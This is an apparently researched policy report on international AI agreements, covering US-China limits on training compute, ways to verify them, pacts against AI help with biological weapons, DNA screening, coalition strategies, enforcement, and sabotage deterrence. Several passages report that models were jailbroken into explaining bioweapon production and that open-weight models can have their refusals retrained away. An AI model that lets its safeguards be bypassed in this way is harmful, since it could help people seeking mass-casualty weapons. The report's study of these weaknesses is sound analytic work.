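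Much of the progress may also come from better training data, which a ban on algorithm research would miss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year, which is slower than the threefold estimate. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, inspectors would have to watch the people who clean and select text, who far outnumber the designers of new algorithms.

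Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit would cover gains from better data and algorithms as well as from more chips. In a rival state, it would be harder to check than a chip count, because inspectors would have to test the model. They could do that in a neutral data centre, with secret test text, but they would also need to know that the developer had not submitted a weaker model.

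A limit on loss also does not cover anything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason at length, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

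In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the leading companies' models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

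A limit on computing power handles this better if it counts every stage of training. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning for this reason. But their limit on further training is a thousandth of 10^26, and 29 chips could reach it in 100 days. No limit on training covers the extra computing power a finished model uses for longer reasoning before it answers.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

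Daley starts from a more modest agreement without a cap. The United States and China would each declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. A joint technical office would receive authenticated records of chip use, compare them with the inventories, and ask for a visit if they didn't match. Neither country would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was building and have less reason to prepare for the worst.

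Daley thinks even this could fail, because better monitoring increases the fear of spying, and a government that fears spying shares less. For example, a rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a new model was due. The monitored government also has to consider what its rival might later learn from stored records with better AI. Opponents of the agreement at home add to the problem when they use the remaining uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access.

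The argument is plausible, but Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed because monitoring had improved. Better satellites helped make the missile limits of the 1970s possible, but satellites needed nobody's permission. They can also help with AI by finding large data centres, but other states will be able to see what happens inside only through records that the owner agrees to provide, and Daley's argument applies to those records.

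Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should be designed to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, so that it doesn't depend on inspectors to ignore what they see. Before the system went into use, technicians would test how much someone could learn by combining many reports. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the data and give the monitored state proof of how others had handled it. The neutral data centre is an attempt at this. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks, but so far only in six narrowly defined checking tasks. Harack and colleagues add that any government could take a simpler precaution now by building AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors would have less to discover.

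Daley also wants a trusted panel to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, with independent teams repeating the tests. The panel would publish its conclusions and its confidence in them, but not the methods. Opponents could then no longer cite each imagined trick as proof that the agreement was worthless. The panel would not help if either government distrusted its members, and governments that can't agree on inspectors may not agree on a panel either.

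Joint tests of a verification system could begin before any treaty talks. Daley proposes rounds much shorter than the two decades of testing behind the nuclear test ban, perhaps starting with separate national trials or unofficial ones. American and Chinese engineers could use a data centre with no secrets, where one team would try to hide a small training run and the other would try to learn more from the records than the rules allowed. Neither government would yet depend on the system, so a failure would do them little harm.

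## Could states agree to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons?

A cap on training would restrict AI for medicine and business along with AI for weapons. Governments could instead agree only to prohibit companies from letting their AI help anyone make a biological weapon. Rivals should find this easier to accept. The United States and China may each hope that military AI will give it an advantage over the other, but neither benefits if a private group obtains a dangerous pathogen, because an epidemic in one country could reach the other within days.

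Private groups have tried to use biological weapons before. In 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo sect, which later attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Nobody was hurt, because the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. A better-informed group might not make that mistake. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

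This would be a shallow agreement, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for the two governments, since neither was planning to arm terrorists. It would require more of companies, which would have to test their models, turn away some customers and perhaps hold back a model while a competitor released one.

### What the law already requires

Article IV of the BWC obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" the making or keeping of banned weapons anywhere under its control, so it covers private people as well as the state. In 2004 the UN Security Council imposed a similar duty on every country, including those outside the treaty, through Resolution 1540. This came after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution bars governments from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,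 and requires them to outlaw such efforts and control the materials. Russia co-sponsored it and China voted for it. A committee collects reports from governments, but it has no inspectors and can't punish a country whose laws are weak.

Neither text mentions AI. The laws that governments passed to comply mostly punish people who try to make a weapon. They don't specify how a developer should test a model, or what should happen if a chatbot gives a stranger useful help with making one. Resolution 1540 requires controls on technology, but only on items covered by treaties, export-control arrangements or national lists, which don't normally include general-purpose chatbots. A rule specific to AI would give developers and DNA suppliers duties that apply before anyone has committed a crime.

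States might not need a new treaty to do this. BWC members can record a shared understanding of what an article requires, as they did in 1996 on the use of biological weapons. At the 2027 review conference, they could agree that the duty to "prevent" in Article IV covers the developers of AI models, though any member could block the wording. Frederico Meyer, who chairs the BWC working group, opened its August session by citing reports of viruses designed with AI and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse, according to CBW Events.

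### How much does AI help a beginner?

The largest laboratory trial so far found that chatbots were of little benefit to novices. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a Massachusetts laboratory, working on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

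So few people finished that, even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed. However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real group would have to obtain.

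AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

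Developers have also found that their models help to some degree. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials measured progress towards acquiring a biological weapon, and the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

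Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from studies like these that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also cite a later analysis, which argues that this barrier is exaggerated, so such trials understate the danger, and reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. All the models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, and people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners. The evidence is strong enough to justify precautions that impose little burden, though it doesn't show that an amateur can now build a weapon.

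### Five promises and how to check them

Governments could require developers to test each new model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release. Good tests exist, but the pass mark is hard to set. In November 2026 the American company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which compares its open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models, eight of them Chinese. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert. All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent, so they would all have failed under a treaty that used the median expert's score as its threshold.

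Outsiders can test an open model as soon as it is released, but with a closed model, the developer has to give them access or report its own results. Chan and colleagues describe how a company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model got a certain score on a test, without revealing the model itself. The method still takes a great deal of computing for large models, and it can't rule out dangerous abilities that the test missed.

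A promise that AI models will refuse dangerous questions may be the easiest to check. A foreign tester could open an ordinary account, send secret questions and count the refusals, which would expose almost no company or government secrets. Testers would have to keep changing the questions so that developers couldn't train their models to recognise them.

American models currently refuse high-risk biological requests more often than Chinese ones. Reflection sent 398 such requests to each of 13 open models. The three that refused most were American: Muse Glimmer (77.1 per cent), Beam (64.6) and GPT-OSS-120B (61.3). The other ten, including all eight Chinese models, each refused 35.9 per cent or less. Reflection was grading its own model against competitors, but the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions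 than the American models it was compared with.

The leading closed American models have further layers of protection. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens conversations in real time and that Meta claims its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of requests about biological weapons. But a high refusal rate on plain questions is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined user. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to explain how to make biological weapons (Vallance, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, 2026). Moonshot began an internal review.

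China could fairly easily add biology to the question banks that its chatbot companies already keep for their regulator. A national framework issued in 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk, but it is only guidance.

**Restricting specialised biological models.** Some AI models work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They can't refuse harmful requests because they can't represent what the user wants. Researchers have used them to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has published a complete design and test of a new human pathogen, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building defences before anyone can.

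The obvious safeguard is to restrict the riskiest tools to researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified. This would be a large change. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, and 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous ones it assessed were fully open source. Universities make many of these tools, often with far less computing power than a chatbot needs, so inspectors could not find them by counting chips. Inspectors could check public websites and audit the lists of approved users, but would probably miss a copy passed between colleagues.

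Anyone who wants to turn a digital design into a living virus needs physical DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. The trials suggest that AI helps more with planning than with laboratory work, so screening could still stop someone after a chatbot had helped them plan.

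*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes targets that a treaty could borrow. By 2030, more than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic test purchases. Test purchases would work in China as well as in the United States if both governments authorised them. But Joshua and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through, so inspectors would have to report the share of companies that failed without naming them.

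Screening also has gaps. Researchers found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing software missed them, though updated software catches many more. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own machines, so no supplier can check what they make. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into these machines. They also describe SecureDNA, a system that checks an order against a hazard database without revealing either one to the other side. A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign database without exposing its customers' research.

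The new US policy on DNA screening covers only federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend it to everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that rules for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. Foreign suppliers would screen because they want American customers. These rules would have less effect in China, where suppliers also have a large market at home.

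**Sharing incidents.** If an American company bans a user who keeps asking for help with a pathogen, that person may try a Chinese model next. A warning through the incident channel agreed in Washington could help. By September 2026 Anthropic had already said that it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. But a government could keep an incident secret with little risk of being found out, and an American company would hesitate to give a name to Chinese police, who might call a dissident a terrorist. The two sides could avoid some of these problems by sharing the user's method without the name.

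### Models that nobody can recall

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals to answer dangerous questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they can retrain the model or delete the code that blocks harmful requests. Chan and colleagues add that monitoring, filters and the power to cut off a user all depend on the developer controlling the model, and the developer loses that control once it releases the weights.

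China's leading models are almost all open, so a ban on releasing dangerous ones would hurt Chinese companies more than most of their American rivals. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. If the lag in biological skill is roughly the same, any dangerous capability of a closed American model might be available for download within a year. American companies release open models too, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged this.

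*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. Some companies have started setting their own rules. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Before release, DeepSeek will test each model without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download the model won't have them. Chemical and biological risk is one of the four areas it will test.

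DeepSeek's rules for releasing models get stricter as a model's abilities rise, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A model weaker than the best existing open model needs only to pass the ordinary safety tests. If a model equals or beats the best open model, an internal ethics committee has to approve its release. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will release it only with a sufficient margin of safety. These rules are sensible, but DeepSeek wrote them itself and can change them, and Liu doubts that companies will always follow such rules when they conflict with profits.

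Reflection used similar reasoning when it decided that Beam would not add to the risk from models that were already available. Beam scored highest of all 13 models on the human-pathogen questions, but four others were within about a point. Reflection also gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection rightly concluded only that neither model gave novices much help. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped.

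The larger weakness is comparing each model with those already released. Every company can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, even as the best available model keeps improving. DeepSeek's second tier partly addresses this by comparing the model with fixed red lines as well as with its competitors. In an international agreement, governments would need to set a fixed ceiling for everyone before any company reached it.

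A public release that broke such a ceiling would be easy to detect, but by then it would be too late to stop the model spreading, because thousands of people might have copies by the next morning. To be useful, a check has to happen before release, for example during a waiting period in which testers from both countries examine the model. Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training, or alter the weights to make retraining harder. Researchers have partly got around both methods, so neither can replace a decision not to release the model.

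### Exchange or bargain?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, want American and Chinese specialists to meet regularly and share their methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, including AI help with biological weapons. They think governments should not negotiate over any of this yet, and neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, which each leader had his own reasons to make. They don't want the talks to aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, and they would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

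Their practical argument is strong. One reason the 2024 Geneva talks went badly is that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. A narrow exchange gives both sides less to argue about. DeepSeek's policy is also some evidence for their approach, since a Chinese company adopted safeguards without any American concession.

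The approach works best for precautions that make a country safer whatever its rivals do, such as better screening of DNA orders. But a company that withholds a model's weights may lose customers to one that releases them, and the public is no safer if the other company's model is equally dangerous. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other, which is the usual reason for making a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to work together on making open models safer, but warn against using the talks to press China to restrict them, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. They are probably right about how China would react, but their plan leaves the hardest problem, whether to release a dangerous model, to each company's judgment. They allow that red lines and limits on release might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

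### What a government could still do

All five promises restrain companies and private people. A government with a secret weapons programme has its own scientists and laboratories, can make its own DNA, and can retrain an open model that nobody monitors. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states proportionally less, because states start with more skill, but warn that even a small improvement could matter more when a state makes it. Screening might still catch a country that has to buy its supplies abroad, as Iraq did. Governments have to rely on other means against a more self-sufficient state. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to trace an attack to its source as one form of deterrence.

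Exceptions for approved researchers would create another problem. Vaccine scientists need answers that a chatbot should refuse to give a stranger, so any sensible agreement would let some institutions use less restricted models, and each government would want to choose its own institutions. The United States already limits Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. The Chinese company MiniMax has withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public and will offer them to a few domestic research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The reported abilities were in hacking and code-breaking, but a company could treat biology the same way. Russia could put its Defence Ministry's institute at Sergiyev Posad on its list of approved institutions and call the work defensive, and foreign governments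 would have no right to inspect it.

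## Who should join first, and what happens to a state that cheats?

Governments that want rules for AI have to choose whom to negotiate with first. They could invite every country, begin with the United States and China, begin with the democracies, or go ahead with whichever states are willing. The choice affects enforcement, because a group that makes no AI chips and buys few AI products has little to withhold from a state that cheats.

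### A treaty for everyone

António Guterres wants a global framework for AI, and China says the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. Under a universal treaty, developers could not escape the rules by moving to another country, and governments that helped write those rules could not easily dismiss them as someone else's. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and its own inspectors.

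The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the Chemical Weapons Convention between themselves. In 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles, and in 1990 they agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of those they had. The 1990 agreement never took effect, but it helped negotiators in Geneva finish the wider treaty in 1992. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew out of identical drafts that the two countries submitted in 1967.

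Universal treaties are also slow. A working group started work on the CWC in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. AI would change many times in 17 years, so a universal treaty looks more plausible as the last stage of an agreement than as the first.

### Washington and Beijing first

Scher and colleagues want the two leading countries, the United States and China, to start. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if both countries paused. A lasting limit would therefore eventually have to cover all other countries. The two governments would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and use sanctions and visa bans against those that still refused.

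Other advocates would start with much less. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, suggests that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends that they draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them, which would keep a later agreement possible.

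The NPT shows that other countries may join a treaty after two rivals agree on it. About 60 states signed it on the first day in 1968, and it promised those without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by those that had them. But France and China stayed out until 1992. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Countries with no frontier AI company would have a similar complaint about an American-Chinese agreement that stopped them from ever having one.

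The bigger problem is finding terms that both China and the United States would accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States will need threats to get a mutual deal. The United States would lose its lead under an equal ceiling on training, and China would have little reason to sign an unequal one. The two might still agree if both came to fear the technology more than they feared each other, or if the American lead became too small to be worth protecting.

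### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for starting with democracies in an October 2024 essay. Under his "entente" strategy, democracies would secure the supply chain for AI chips, build powerful systems quickly, and keep the chips from their adversaries. They would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Eventually even hostile governments would be better off accepting those benefits than competing. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his reason: "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate".

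In the coalition Amodei described in June 2026, members would share chips and chipmaking machines, defend each other against hostile AI, and coordinate their safety rules. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the rules Amodei wants as outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would.

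By September, Amodei was proposing to deal with authoritarian governments sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies in democracies to agree on limits and for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", though he said these steps need not happen strictly in order. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident channel with China and said he aimed to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

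The Missile Technology Control Regime is the closest precedent. Seven democracies set it up in 1987 as an informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Argentina scrapped a missile programme and joined in 1993. Russia joined in 1995, after the United States sanctioned it over a sale of rocket technology to India and then offered to cooperate in space. China promised in the 1990s to follow the rules, partly to get American sanctions lifted, but the members did not admit it when it applied in 2004. The regime worked best on countries that needed something from its members. Russia needed money in the 1990s, but China now makes its own AI chips, though they are not as good as American ones.

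Chinese officials saw Amodei's September plan as containment. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the American government. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, but the controls could still be good policy.

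A state can apply pressure while negotiating, as the United States did with Russia over missiles, but the other side has to know what it could do to end the pressure. Under the June plan, China could get chips by joining the coalition, but only if it gave up AI-powered repression. The Communist Party is very unlikely to accept that condition because it relies on surveillance to stay in power. Separate talks on safety don't impose the condition, but they don't offer China the chips either.

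Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. He fears that the democracies would race to build systems that nobody knows how to control. Amodei's call for a slower pace partly answers this, but the democracies can slow down only so far if they are to keep a lead over China.

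### The willing, without the great powers

In February 2007 Norway invited governments that were tired of consensus talks on cluster munitions to negotiate separately. Wan and colleagues list four things that made this "Oslo process" work: governments committed to the goal before they negotiated, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups. They adopted a text in May 2008, and 111 states signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

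The ban still affected some outsiders. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016 and blamed the political climate as well as falling orders. But in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks. In March 2025 Lithuania, a democracy, left the ban because it feared a Russian attack. The stigma had some effect on sales but much less on governments that thought they needed the weapons to survive.

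A similar coalition could agree on rules for autonomous weapons, as Wan and colleagues propose, or make the promises of the Paris Call legally binding on its members. It would not limit frontier training, because nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese. But it might have more influence over AI than the Oslo group had over cluster bombs, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies make important chipmaking tools. ASML's machines contain American parts, though, which gives the US government some control over where they are sold, so the Dutch could hardly use them as leverage against American wishes.

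### Making it costly to stay out

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combined a penalty for non-members with help for poorer members. From 1990 members banned imports of the restricted chemicals from non-members, and they later banned exports to non-members and imports of some products containing the chemicals. A country that wanted to sell refrigerators abroad therefore had good reason to join. Non-members that met the treaty's limits could get an exemption. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund for them. China and India had objected to the original terms, and both joined within two years of the fund's creation. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

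The members also dealt sensibly with a breach. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making the chemicals by the deadline. The other members supported aid to close its factories but limited its exports of them mostly to former Soviet neighbours, and Russian production ended in 2000. Governments could agree on this more easily than they would on AI, because companies already had substitutes for most of the chemicals and no country expected the chemicals to bring it military power.

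An AI agreement could copy the trade rule by having members sell advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services only to countries that accepted the limits and the monitoring. This would put more pressure on the Gulf monarchies than on China. Even so, in testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If so, chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China and also what it would least like to give up.

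The possible rewards also differ in how easily members could take them back.

| Offer | Who would want it most | Could others withdraw it after a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Gulf states, and China for now | They could stop new deliveries, but the buyer keeps the chips it has |
| Online access to frontier models | Countries without a leading developer | Almost at once |
| Model weights and training methods | Almost every country | No |
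| Security guarantees | States that fear a stronger neighbour | Yes, but other allies would then doubt their own guarantees |

Steady benefits deter cheating better than a single payment does. In an example using Downs and colleagues' model, cheating is worth 10 and the state values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's. If the benefits are worth 1 a year, the other members have to threaten to suspend them for 15 years to deter cheating. If they are worth 4 a year, three years are enough. The shorter threat is more credible, since governments rarely keep up a punishment for 15 years when it also costs them sales.

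Online access to models would suit this purpose well. Anthropic, for example, already refuses it to companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. But users can keep some of what a model produces, and Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the outputs of Western ones, against the developers' rules. Access to finished medicines or weather forecasts would carry less risk, but it would also be worth less to China, which can develop its own.

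South Korea relied on American troops, so security guarantees helped persuade it to give up a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. The United States can't offer China anything similar. It could promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces, but China would want to check, and that would expose some of the most secret American military systems.

### From a discovered breach to a response

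Someone has to detect a breach, establish who was responsible, decide that it calls for a response, and carry out that response. If the records of a Chinese data centre showed a forbidden training run, foreign governments could spend months arguing over whether the state or the company had ordered it. A treaty could avoid this by making each government answerable for every large run on its territory. The government might have a week to stop a forbidden run and hand over the records. If it failed, the other governments would treat the breach as its own.

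Many arms-control treaties send serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where a single veto can stop any response. The two states most able to break an AI treaty could each veto action on their own breach, just as the United States in 1986 vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment on Nicaragua. Either could also protect an ally, as Russia protected Assad after his chemical attacks. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the mandate of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for the sanctions. Eleven countries then set up their own monitoring team.

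The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. An automatic penalty therefore works best when it depends on governments that want to apply it. In an AI agreement, chip deliveries could stop unless the suppliers voted to renew them, and China and Russia would have no vote.

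Members can suspend benefits quickly and restore them if the breach ends. Wider sanctions would hurt more, but China, unlike a small country, can retaliate strongly enough to force a truce. In October 2025, it tightened its controls on rare earths, which many manufacturers need. The United States threatened much higher tariffs, and within weeks both sides suspended some of their measures.

The injured state could also match the breach by training beyond the limit itself. This was the usual remedy under nuclear treaties, where a few extra missiles seldom mattered before the other side could respond. With AI, the cheating state might have a finished model before the injured state started training. A government could keep chips and plans ready for this, but its rival might see the preparations as a sign that it planned to cheat. Leaving the treaty would free both sides from the limit, which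 may be what the cheating state wanted.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The strategy does not require a treaty. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state would start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if necessary. If every government expects this, none should attempt such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

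Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. To keep the threat from starting a war by accident, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Critics doubt that anyone could identify the moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say that red lines in AI development are unclear, that progress is hard to observe, and that a victim could not easily tell who had attacked it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that the proposal only works if rivals can watch each other's progress. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a red line, but companies are approaching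 it gradually. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already starting to help build its successors across the industry. Because each further step is small, a government would struggle to justify bombing a data centre over any single one.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer can restore an earlier saved copy if its training run is corrupted. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. A delay won't deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it finishes. Better protection for AI projects would make this worse by leaving only the threat of missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

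In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their plan. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. In their view, states that can disrupt each other's projects will also have a reason to accept inspections, to avoid being attacked by mistake.

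The last point is their strongest, but MIRI argues that it is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to strike and is supposed to get them by threatening to strike. MIRI instead proposes a much earlier red line, such as a large concentration of AI chips, which a rival could see without entering the site. That would make MAIM much like the treaties that limit computing power, with sabotage as the penalty.

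Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the bombing in June 2025 also made that programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither did China when American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, yet President Johnson decided against it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons today, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would be far riskier.

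### Working with repressive governments

Some people object to including authoritarian states even if the agreement would work. A summit or a seat on a council gives a ruler standing he can use against critics at home. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. If an agreement gave Beijing an equal say in writing the rules, democracies would lose some of that influence.

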